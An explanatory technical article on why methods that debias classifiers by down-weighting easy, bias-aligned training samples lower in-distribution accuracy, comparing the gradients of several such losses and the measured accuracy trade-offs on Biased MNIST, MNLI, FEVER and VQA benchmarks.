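# Why debiasing by down-weighting easy samples costs in-distribution accuracy, and how the cost is measured

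## Biased training data and the two kinds of test

Debiasing means training a model so that its predictions do not depend on a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo collection in which boats are the only objects that appear on water. A classifier can identify every boat in that collection by detecting water, but that method will fail on a boat in a dry dock.

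Many debiasing methods down-weight training samples that a model could get right from a spurious cue alone, so that the model learns mostly from samples where the cue does not help. This usually raises accuracy on data where the cue fails, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary test data, which resembles the training set. There are several competing explanations for that loss, and the terms they use are easiest to define with a toy dataset.

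### Biased MNIST

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, built the toy dataset Biased MNIST by colouring the backgrounds of a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits is assigned a different colour. An image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours with probability 1 − ρ. The colour always identifies the digit at ρ = 1 and carries no information about it at ρ = 0.1, where all ten colours are equally likely. Bahng and colleagues trained at values of ρ between 0.99 and 0.999.

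The background colour is the bias feature because it predicts the label (the right answer) in the training data but is not part of the intended task. The shape of the digit is the core feature, which determines the label. Bahng and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether changing the feature would change the label. For example, a frog is still a frog when it moves from a swamp to a desert, so the background is not a core feature.

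An image is bias-aligned if its colour points to the correct digit and bias-conflicting if its colour points to a wrong one. The bias strength ρ is the share of training images that are bias-aligned, so at ρ = 0.99 the 60,000 training images of MNIST split into roughly 59,400 aligned and 600 conflicting. Only a rule based on the digit rather than the colour classifies both kinds correctly, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out for a similar dataset, Colored MNIST.

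There are two ways to test a model. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on test data with the same spurious correlation as the training set (the same ρ). Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on test data where the correlation is absent (ρ = 0.1) or the colour is always wrong (ρ = 0). Some idealised rules, whose figures follow from the definitions alone, show how much the two accuracies can differ.

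| Rule | ID test, ρ = 0.99 | OOD test, ρ = 0.1 | OOD test, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the colour's digit | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| Read the shape perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule out the colour's digit, pick another at random | 0.1% | 10% | 11% |

The colour rule and perfect reading score almost the same on the ID test. The last rule, which has the bias backwards, scores noticeably worse on that test, but its reversed bias even raises its score slightly on the test at ρ = 0. Correcting for more bias than the data contain, so that the model errs in the opposite direction, is called bias over-estimation.

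A line of arithmetic is useful for everything that follows:

ID accuracy = ρ × (accuracy on aligned samples) + (1 − ρ) × (accuracy on conflicting samples)

At ρ = 0.99, the conflicting samples contribute at most one percentage point to in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and debiasing normally improves accuracy on them. So if ID accuracy falls after debiasing, the model has started to misclassify aligned images, where colour and shape agree.

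Papers do not use these terms consistently. Bahng and colleagues call ID accuracy "biased" and OOD accuracy "unbiased", and later papers sometimes also call the ρ = 0 test "unbiased", although a colour that is always wrong is still informative. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) uses an unrelated dataset that is also called Biased MNIST, with digits placed in a 3×3 grid and seven separate sources of bias. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

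### Why ordinary training relies on the colour

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images. The loss on one image grows as the network assigns less probability to the right label. At ρ = 0.99, the colour rule solves 99 images in 100. Once the network has found that rule, the loss on aligned images is close to zero, and they cause almost no further change to its parameters. Any further training towards recognising digits by shape comes from the one image in 100 that the rule gets wrong. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, describe the outcome as a local minimum where the error on the minority stays high but the majority keeps the average low.

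A network comes to depend on a spurious cue only if the cue is both reliable in the training data and easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues showed that ease of learning matters by swapping the task and the cue on Colored MNIST while keeping the correlation between them equally strong. A network trained to identify the digit came to depend on colour and was much less accurate on uncorrelated test data than a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to identify the colour and the digit was the spurious cue, accuracy barely dropped.

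Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. With colour as the harmful cue, the loss on aligned samples dropped quickly to near zero. The loss on conflicting samples first rose, and began to fall only after the network had nearly solved the aligned samples. This would be expected if the network learns the colour rule first, because growing confidence in colour makes it more confident in the wrong answer on every conflicting image. Much of implicit debiasing, described below, relies on this observation.

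The network can rely on the bias feature, colour, to varying degrees and still learn something about shape. In Bahng and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network at ρ = 0.99 still classified shapes fairly well when the colours became random, and its accuracy fell to about chance only at ρ = 0.999.

### The biased model, and how to get one

A down-weighting method uses a biased model, an auxiliary model that predicts the label from the bias feature, to find training samples that can be classified correctly from that feature alone. When the biased model gives a sample's correct label a high probability, the method reduces that sample's contribution to the gradient used to update the parameters of the main model, the one researchers want to debias. The size of the reduction depends on the loss function. At test time, the main model normally makes predictions without the biased model.

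Han and colleagues tried several biased models on Biased MNIST. One was a small network whose filters cover a single pixel, so it can detect colour but not the shape of a stroke. Another had an ordinary architecture but was given only the coloured background. They also tried a second copy of the main model's architecture, trained in the ordinary way on the same images, expecting it to pick up the colour by itself.

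Debiasing is explicit when the designer knows the bias feature in advance or has annotations of it. Methods that use the single-pixel network or the background-only network are explicit, because someone must already know that colour is the problem. A method that uses the plain copy is implicit, because it has to infer the bias, usually from what a model learns easily.

Papers differ on where to draw the line between explicit and implicit debiasing methods. Shrestha and colleagues reserve "explicit" for methods that read bias labels during training, so they class cue-prone architectures as implicit. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening of a Bayesian Neural Network*, also list the work of Bahng and colleagues as implicit, while Han and colleagues list it as explicit. For understanding errors in the training weights, it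 is more useful to ask whether a method relies on prior knowledge of the bias, because a designer who picks single-pixel filters has already decided what the biased model should and should not detect.

In language tasks, the explicit route usually means giving the biased model only part of the input or a few crude features. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) did both in *Mind the Trade-off*, for tasks that require comparing two sentences. For one kind of bias, they trained a simple classifier on features such as the percentage of words in one sentence that also occur in the other. For another, they gave the biased model only one of the two sentences. For questions about images, a biased model can be given the question without the image.

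Implicit methods vary more in how they train the biased model. Nam and colleagues used a loss that emphasises samples the model already gets right, which amplifies whatever it learned first. Shrestha and colleagues list other ways to limit a model's capacity: using fewer parameters, training on a small subset of the data for a few epochs (passes through the data), or attaching a classifier to an intermediate layer. All of these methods assume that the bias feature is easier to learn than the core feature. That assumption is less reliable when the bias is weak, and the supposedly biased model may then learn the task itself, as *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) acknowledges.

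Some methods need no biased model. With annotations, a method can group samples by their combination of label and bias feature, then divide each sample's loss by the size of its group so that rare combinations count for more. Shrestha and colleagues included this approach, group up-weighting, among their explicit methods.

### Four pairs of datasets

Researchers cannot set ρ in a real dataset, so they pair an ordinary dataset, which supplies the training data and the ID test, with a test set on which a known cue no longer reliably predicts the label. Much of the evidence comes from four such pairs.

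**MNLI with HANS and MNLI-hard.** Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected the 433,000 sentence pairs of MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The "matched" test sets come from the genres in the training data, and the "mismatched" ones come from other genres. Utama and colleagues count both as in-distribution.

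One cue in MNLI is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule "if the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could learn a second shortcut for them and keep the first. McCoy and colleagues then generated HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs with full overlap, half of which are entailments. In one type of non-entailment, the premise is a passive sentence such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor."

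MNLI-hard targets a different cue, the wording of the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 53.9% of the matched test set correctly, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers who had to write a contradiction, for example, tended to use words like "nobody" and "never". MNLI-hard consists of the test pairs that this classifier got wrong.

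**FEVER with FEVER-Symmetric.** The task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that phrases such as "did not" in the claim are associated with the label "refutes" regardless of the evidence. For their symmetric test set, they wrote a second claim-evidence pair for each original, with the same label but a contrary fact, and then also matched each claim with the other pair's evidence. Every claim in the 956 pairs appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that reads only the claim can't exceed 50% accuracy.

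**QQP with PAWS.** QQP contains over 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labeled for whether the two questions mean the same thing. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) notes that pairs with many words in common usually have the same meaning. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. The test set derived from QQP has 677 pairs, most of them not duplicates.

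**VQA v2 with VQA-CP v2.** A model answers a question about an image. The bias feature is the wording of the question, since some answers are far more common than others for a given type of question. VQA v2, which *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced, weakens this cue by pairing similar images that have different answers to the same question, such as two fire hydrants of different colours (*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, 2024). Its random split still gives training and test data the same distribution of answers. VQA-CP v2 redistributes the data so that the two distributions differ. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes grouping the questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigning the groups so that no combination occurs in both training and test data. *MUTANT* (2020) reports 65 question types, with 245,000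 questions for training and 220,000 for testing. Because VQA-CP v2 reshuffles the questions of VQA v2, researchers train a separate model on each dataset. In the other pairs, they use one trained model for both tests.

These OOD tests differ in how the cue relates to the label. On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric the cue is uninformative, much like colour at ρ = 0.1. PAWS is closer to ρ = 0, so a model that answered "not a duplicate" to every pair with high overlap would do well there without understanding either question. A high OOD score alone is therefore ambiguous, and ID accuracy is one check on it.

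### The puzzle

In principle, a debiased model should pass that check easily, because the core feature determines the label on every sample, including the aligned ones. A model that has learned to read digits better should still recognise a 7 on its usual background. Utama and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. If the improvement comes from better reasoning, the model should keep its accuracy on unambiguous examples that the ordinary model already got right, even when those examples contain the bias.

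Debiased models often fall short of this. Utama and colleagues trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on FEVER with ordinary training and with product-of-experts, a down-weighting method. Product-of-experts raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 57.9% to 61.7%, but lowered it on FEVER's own development set from 85.8% to 83.3%.

Utama and colleagues ask whether such methods improve language understanding or merely bias the model in another direction. A third possibility is that the model reads the evidence somewhat better than before but loses some correct answers that it got from phrases like "did not". A network can recognise digits almost without using their colour because the task is easy, but weighing a claim against evidence is hard, and a model that does it imperfectly relies on such phrases for some of its correct answers.

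## How the training losses down-weight easy samples

Down-weighting methods differ in how they turn the biased model's output into a smaller training signal, and the easiest way to compare them is to compute the gradient on a single sample. The main model gives each label a score, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −log p, where p without an index is the probability of the true label. The gradient of this loss on the true label's logit is

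−(1 − p)

Training moves a logit in the direction opposite its gradient, so a negative gradient on the true label's logit raises that logit. The further the gradient is from zero, the more the sample changes the model.

In one example MNLI pair, the hypothesis only repeats words from the premise. A biased model that detects only word overlap gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and neutral and contradiction 0.05 each. The main model, at the start of training, gives each label 1/3. If entailment is correct, the pair is bias-aligned, and ordinary training puts a gradient of −0.67 on the entailment logit. In the formulas below, b is the biased model's probability for the true label, here 0.9.

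### Multiplying the loss by a weight

The simplest method multiplies each sample's loss by 1 − b. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used it as a baseline for their own methods:

L = −(1 − b) log p, with gradient −(1 − b)(1 − p)

In the example the weight is 0.1, so the gradient shrinks from −0.67 to −0.067.

Debiased focal loss makes the reduction steeper. The original focal loss gives less weight to samples that a model already classifies confidently. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced the model's own confidence with that of a biased model. In the form that *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) gives for its re-implementation, the loss is

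L = −(1 − b)^γ log p, with gradient −(1 − b)^γ (1 − p)

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 weights each sample by 1 − b. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout, which shrinks the gradient in the example to −0.0067.

Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, compares the losses of the two models. Its weight is the biased model's share of their combined cross-entropy:

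W = log b / (log b + log p), with gradient −W(1 − p) if W is held fixed during the update

In the example, the biased model's loss is 0.105 and the main model's is 1.10, so W is about 0.09 and the gradient is −0.058. W rises as the main model learns the sample. Once the main model also gives entailment a probability of 0.9, the two losses are equal and W is 0.5, whereas the weight 1 − b would still be 0.1.

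LfF trains both models at the same time, and the biased model has a loss of its own, generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q, where p is the biased model's probability for the true label and q lies between 0 and 1

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the biased model gives to the labeled class. At q = 0.5, a sample with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, and one with p = 0.05 keeps 22%, so the biased model still learns something from the samples it gets wrong. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) compared a biased model trained with this loss to one trained on explicit bias labels. They found that the labels produced a wider gap between the average weights of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples.

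Just Train Twice uses two weights. It first trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited time and lists the training samples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model with the loss on those samples multiplied by a constant u > 1, so the gradient is −u(1 − p) on the listed samples and −(1 − p) on all others. The first model classified the example correctly, so the example keeps its gradient of −0.67, but its share of the total training signal falls. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) tested a more extreme version as a baseline, deleting every sample that the biased model classified correctly.

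### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the products to add up to 1, and applies cross-entropy to the result. Writing c for the combined probability of the true label:

c = softmax(log p + log b) at the true label, L = −log c, with gradient −(1 − c)

This gradient updates only the main model. In the example, the main model's probabilities are uniform, so the combined probabilities equal the biased model's. That makes c 0.9 and the gradient −0.10.

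*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) explains the down-weighting for a task with two labels, where each model outputs a single logit. The two logits are added, so a biased model that is confident and correct shifts the main model's gradient curve. A main model that has learned nothing about the sample then receives a gradient as small as the one an ordinary model would receive only when it already gave the correct label a probability of 90%.

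If the biased model is uniform, the shift is zero and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. If it is confident and wrong, the main model keeps receiving a large gradient even after it has learned the right answer. Suppose neutral is correct in the example and the main model already gives it 0.9, with 0.05 for each of the other labels. The combined probability of neutral is then 0.49, and the gradient on its logit is −0.51. The gradient would be −0.10 in ordinary training and −0.095 with 1 − b weighting.

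To see which samples fall into this group, Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MNLI training pairs that a small language model got wrong with high confidence. The model predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and almost all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It predicted entailment for another 51%, most of which had high word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

He and colleagues split the loss into parts. Apart from a constant, it equals

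−log p + log(b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + …)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows when the main model puts its probability on the same labels as the biased model. When the biased model is certain and correct, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so the sample has no effect on training.

Product of experts uses all of the biased model's probabilities, while 1 − b weighting uses only the one for the true label. Clark and colleagues showed that this matters in a synthetic test, where they added a token to MNLI hypotheses that named the correct label only 3% of the time and so usually ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model gave the true label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every sample, so the 1 − b weights were nearly equal and almost useless. When the token became random at test time, accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with 1 − b weighting and 77.3% with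 product of experts.

The difference comes from the gradients. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the gradient on the ruled-out label's logit is 0.33 in ordinary training and about 0.17 under 1 − b weighting, which shrinks every gradient by the same factor. Under product of experts it is only 0.03, because the biased model already gives that label a low probability. The main model therefore learns little from the token, and most of its gradient goes into distinguishing the other two labels.

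The two kinds of loss also handle multiple biases differently. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the biased models in product of experts, but average their predictions in debiased focal loss. Adding a second copy of the example's biased model shrinks the product-of-experts gradient from −0.10 to −0.006, but doesn't change the debiased focal loss gradient.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

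Clark and colleagues justify multiplying the probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that the bias feature and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. The main model can then learn the part of the prediction that does not depend on the bias. To test what happens when this assumption fails, they added two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. On 80% of samples, the first token indicated the correct label with 90% probability, and on the rest it was random. The second token showed whether the first was informative or random, but the biased model received only the first.

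When the first token was random, the main model trained with product of experts gave the label that token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give about 33%. The main model had learned to use the second token to detect when the biased model was unreliable, and it subtracted the biased model's expected contribution in those cases. At test time the main model ran without the biased model, so this subtraction made the label's probability too low.

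Their learned-mixin method avoids this by letting the main model set how much the biased model counts:

c = softmax(log p + g(x) log b) at the true label, L = −log c, with gradient −(1 − c) for a given g

The factor g(x) is a learned, non-negative function of the main model's last hidden layer. The example's gradient is the ordinary −0.67 at g = 0, −0.10 at g = 1, as in product of experts, and −0.006 at g = 2. In the two-token test, g was close to 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model then gave the named label 34.5% on the samples with a random first token, close to the unbiased value.

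The drawback is that training can also push g towards zero everywhere, which brings back ordinary training. To prevent this, the variant called Learned-Mixin +H, or LMH, adds a penalty to the loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) log b))

Here w is a constant and H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. In the example, the entropy falls from 1.10 at g = 0 to 0.39 at g = 1 and 0.04 at g = 2. The penalty therefore pushes g up, which shrinks the gradient on every sample that the biased model solves.

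Clark and colleagues saw this effect on a question-answering dataset whose passages contained distracting sentences. The average g was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. A g of 5 would almost remove the sample in the example from training, but the biased model on that dataset was weak, so the large factor partly made up for its low confidence. They used the OOD test sets to choose w for each experiment, with values from 0.005 to 2.0, so LMH's OOD scores are likely somewhat too high.

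### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, combine the models by multiplying logits. A network that sees only the question produces a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the method multiplies each of the main model's logits by the mask value for that answer:

c = softmax(m₁z₁, m₂z₂, …) at the true label, L = −log c, with gradient −m(1 − c), where m is the true label's mask value

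Cadene and colleagues illustrate this with questions about the colour of a banana. For a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green one, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Training updates the mask network and the main model together.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes RUBi's gradient, even though it leaves the ordinary softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the mask values in the running example are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the main model's logits are all 0, multiplying them by the mask changes nothing, so c stays at 1/3 and the gradient is −0.60, almost as large as in ordinary training. If the logits are all 3, the main model's own probabilities are still 1/3 each, but c rises to 0.86 and the gradient shrinks to −0.12.

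A higher loss on a conflicting sample also does not necessarily mean a larger gradient on the correct answer. With logits of 3 and neutral as the correct label, the gradient on the neutral logit is only −0.05 because its mask value is small, while the gradient on the entailment logit is +0.78. The main model therefore mostly learns to lower the logit of the usual answer, entailment.

### Greedy Gradient Ensemble

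Greedy Gradient Ensemble (GGE) borrows from gradient boosting, in which each new model fits whatever the earlier models left unexplained. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced GGE for VQA in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. The follow-up, *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, analyses the version with softmax outputs, the one that reduces to a familiar loss.

For each label, the residual is the target (1 for the true label, 0 for the others) minus the biased model's probability. The example has residuals of 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. Han and colleagues clip the negative values to zero and use the result, (0.1, 0, 0), as the main model's target in a cross-entropy loss. All terms except the true label's disappear:

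L = −(1 − b) log p

This is exactly 1 − b weighting, with the same gradient of −0.067. Han and colleagues also write it as the ordinary loss minus a second term, which they later multiply by an adjustable coefficient λ.

The clipping is essential because unclipped residuals sum to zero, which makes the loss linear in the logits. The gradient on the true logit would then be −0.10 no matter how much the main model had learned, and the loss would have no minimum.

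The two methods can still produce different models because they obtain b differently. Clark and colleagues train the biased model first and then freeze it. GGE updates its biased models alongside the main model. If there are several biased models, GGE trains each one on the residual of those before it.

### The gradients side by side

The table compares the gradient on the true label's logit when entailment is correct (a bias-aligned sample) and when neutral is correct (a bias-conflicting one). In both cases, the main model gives every label the same probability. The table omits RUBi because its values depend on the size of the logits.

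| Loss | Aligned, b = 0.9 | Conflicting, b = 0.05 | Conflicting ÷ aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| 1 − b weighting, or clipped GGE with softmax | −0.067 | −0.63 | 9.5 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −0.0067 | −0.60 | 90 |
| Learning from Failure | −0.058 | −0.49 | 8.4 |
| Just Train Twice | −0.67 | −0.67u | u |
| Product of experts, or learned-mixin with g = 1 | −0.10 | −0.95 | 9.5 |
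| Learned-mixin, g = 2 | −0.006 | −1.00 | about 160 |

The ratios in the last column are the most informative, since a higher learning rate can make up for gradients that are small for all samples. Their effect depends on the number of samples of each kind. With 99 aligned samples for every conflicting one, the aligned samples under 1 − b weighting contribute a total of 6.6 at the start of training, about ten times as much as the conflicting sample. Under debiased focal loss, the aligned samples contribute 0.66 and the conflicting sample 0.60. The two contributions would also be about equal under 1 − b weighting if the biased model were more confident and gave the aligned samples 0.99 instead of 0.9.

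### Sigmoid outputs and soft targets

The formulas so far assume softmax outputs, where labels compete for a total probability of 1. Many VQA models instead give each answer its own probability through a sigmoid function, so that several answers can be right at once. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which for an answer with target t is

−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), with gradient p − t

With binary cross-entropy and a target of 1 for the correct answer, the gradient on that answer's logit is again −(1 − p). If the residual is used as the target instead, the gradient can change sign. At t = 0.1 and p = 1/3 it is +0.23, so training lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the loss is smallest at p = 0.1. This happens because binary cross-entropy has a second term, with weight 1 − t = 0.9, that penalizes a high p. Under softmax, the 0.1 only scales the loss, which is still smallest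 at p = 1.

The original GGE has this form. Its residual for VQA is 2yσ(−2yH), where y is the label, σ is the sigmoid function and H is the output of the biased models. In the versions with a single biased model, Han and colleagues use a probability as H, so the target for a correct answer is 0.28 when the biased model gives that answer 0.9, and never falls below 0.24. In the version with two biased models, H is the sum of their probabilities, and the target falls to 0.05 when both give the correct answer 0.9. Wrong answers have a target of 0, so the correct answer still ranks first within its sample, but the model learns to give it a low probability whenever the biased models give it a high one.

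Sigmoid outputs alone do not cause this reversal. With b = 0.9 and p = 1/3, multiplying the whole binary loss by 1 − b would keep the target at 1 and give a gradient of −0.067. Clark and colleagues also used a multi-label loss for VQA-CP v2, and applied their methods to each answer as a separate two-class problem. For the same b and p, product of experts then gives a combined probability of 0.82 and a gradient of −0.18, which still raises the correct answer's score. Soft targets do not have to leave probability unassigned either. The confidence regularization of Utama and colleagues softens the targets of biased samples but keeps their total at 1.

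It therefore matters which loss an experiment used:

| Experiments | Outputs and loss |
|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, LfF on images | Softmax cross-entropy |
| He, Karimi Mahabadi and Sanh, each with colleagues, on language tasks | Softmax cross-entropy |
| Clark and colleagues on MNLI | Softmax cross-entropy |
| Clark and colleagues on VQA-CP v2 | Multi-label loss, each answer a two-class problem |
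| Cadene and colleagues, RUBi on VQA | Softmax cross-entropy |
| Han and colleagues, GGE on VQA | Sigmoid outputs, residual as soft target |
| Han and colleagues, GGE on Biased MNIST | Softmax cross-entropy, clipped residual |

GGE's results on Biased MNIST are thus evidence about 1 − b weighting. Its original results on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 come from a loss that trains the model to give low probabilities to correct but predictable answers, so any fall in in-distribution accuracy there could come from that training rather than from down-weighting alone.

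## How the accuracy loss is measured, and how large it is

The basic way to measure how a debiasing loss affects accuracy is to train the same architecture on the same data twice, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with the debiasing loss, and compare the two models on an ID test and an OOD test. Papers usually call it a trade-off when ID accuracy falls and OOD accuracy rises.

### Paired changes on MNLI and FEVER

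Utama and colleagues made this comparison for BERT with five training runs per method. Their biased model took only the hypothesis as input on MNLI and only the claim on FEVER. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with standard deviations where there were several runs.

| Training | MNLI (ID) | MNLI-hard (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric v1 (OOD) | FEVER-Symmetric v2 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
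| Ordinary | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 79.2 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 79.8 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Phrase-based weights | – | – | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |

The in-distribution losses are larger than the noise between runs. With five runs on each side of the comparison, the standard error of a difference on MNLI is about 0.2 points, and product of experts lost 0.8 points. The out-of-distribution gains are less certain. Learned-mixin lost 2.7 points on FEVER and gained 0.5 points on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric, but the standard error of that gain is about 0.8 points, so the true gain could be zero.

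Single runs are much less reliable than averages over several runs. MNLI's official test sets allow few submissions, so Utama and colleagues submitted only one model per method, the one with the median out-of-distribution score. On the mismatched genres, their product-of-experts model scored 0.8 points higher than ordinary BERT, although its five-run mean on the development set was 0.9 points lower than BERT's.

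The last row of the table shows a method by Schuster and colleagues, which computes each sample's weight from the correlation between phrases in the claim and the labels. It matched product of experts on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric and lowered accuracy on FEVER by only 0.3 points. So reweighting can avoid a loss of two or three points, at least on this dataset.

Learned-mixin's 3.8-point loss on MNLI also depends on the experimental setup. Utama and colleagues had no OOD development set for tuning the entropy penalty, so they kept the default weight of 0.03. With the same weight but a biased model based on word overlap, learned-mixin lost little on MNLI and raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.9%. Product of experts raised HANS accuracy to 69.2% and lost 1.6 points on MNLI's matched test set.

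### The DRiFt figures

He et al. tested their method, DRiFt, a form of product of experts, on MNLI and on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task whose sentences derive from image captions. They varied both the biased model and the main model. The main models were BERT and two weaker models without its pre-training: Decomposable Attention (DA), which compares words in the two sentences and ignores word order, and ESIM, which reads each sentence in sequence. All figures are ID accuracy in percent.

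| Training | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, DA | SNLI, ESIM | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, DA | MNLI, ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 89.8 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| DRiFt, handcrafted features | 86.5 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 68.9 |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 84.7 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 56.3 | 68.8 |

The loss ranges from 0.2 to 25.7 points, and much of this variation is explained by the accuracy of the biased model, with more accurate biased models generally causing larger losses. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model scored 61.8%, the handcrafted-feature model 76.7% and the bag-of-words model 81.2%, and the losses increased in the same order for all three main models. On MNLI, the handcrafted-feature and bag-of-words models were almost equally accurate, at 65.4% and 66.1%, and caused similar losses. BERT always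 lost less accuracy than the other two main models.

He and colleagues found that debiasing BERT against hypothesis-only bias on MNLI lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.2 points, while Utama and colleagues found a drop of 0.8 points with the same kind of loss function. He and colleagues did not report a spread, and 0.2 is smaller than the standard deviations in the previous table. They also used a fine-tuned BERT as the biased model, while Utama and colleagues used a smaller recurrent network.

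The training schedules also differed. Because DRiFt converged slowly, He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four. They trained the other architectures for 80 epochs with debiasing and 30 without. This is reasonable for finding out what each method can achieve, but the paired change compares models with different amounts of training. With equal schedules, the accuracy loss might have been larger.

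All these experiments date from 2019 and 2020. They are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how much accuracy a current language model would lose.

### Aligned and conflicting samples

A change in ID accuracy is an average over samples that got better and samples that got worse. MNLI-hard, the 46.1% of the matched test set that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, makes it possible to separate the two. Accuracy on the remaining, easier pairs follows from the figures of Utama and colleagues for the single submitted models:

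| Training | All matched test pairs | Hard pairs | Easier pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 76.8% | about 91% |
| Learned-mixin | 79.5% | 79.2% | about 80% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 79.8% | about 85% |

Learned-mixin's overall loss of 5.1 points therefore combines a gain of 2.4 points on hard pairs with a loss of roughly 11 points on easier ones. For product of experts, the overall loss of 1.8 points combines a gain of 3.0 points on hard pairs with a loss of about 6 on easier ones. The easier pairs are only approximately the bias-aligned ones, because a classifier can also be right or wrong by luck, but accuracy on them clearly falls by much more than the overall loss.

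Some papers report only the difference between the two accuracies. Shrestha and colleagues call it the majority/minority difference and treat a large value as a sign that the model relies on the bias feature. A small value is harder to interpret, because the difference also shrinks when accuracy on the easier pairs falls. In the table, learned-mixin reduces the difference between easier and hard pairs from about 14 points to less than one, but more than four fifths of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the easier pairs.

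The gap can also be small because the architecture cannot detect the bias feature. In Shrestha and colleagues' version of Biased MNIST, one of the seven biases is the position of the digit in the grid. The gap for position was between 2.2 and 8.7 points across methods until they added layers that gave the network access to coordinates. It then rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

### Accuracy by label

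Breaking accuracy down by label can reveal that a model has reversed its bias. On HANS, for example, a model that always answers "entailment" and one that never does both score 50% overall.

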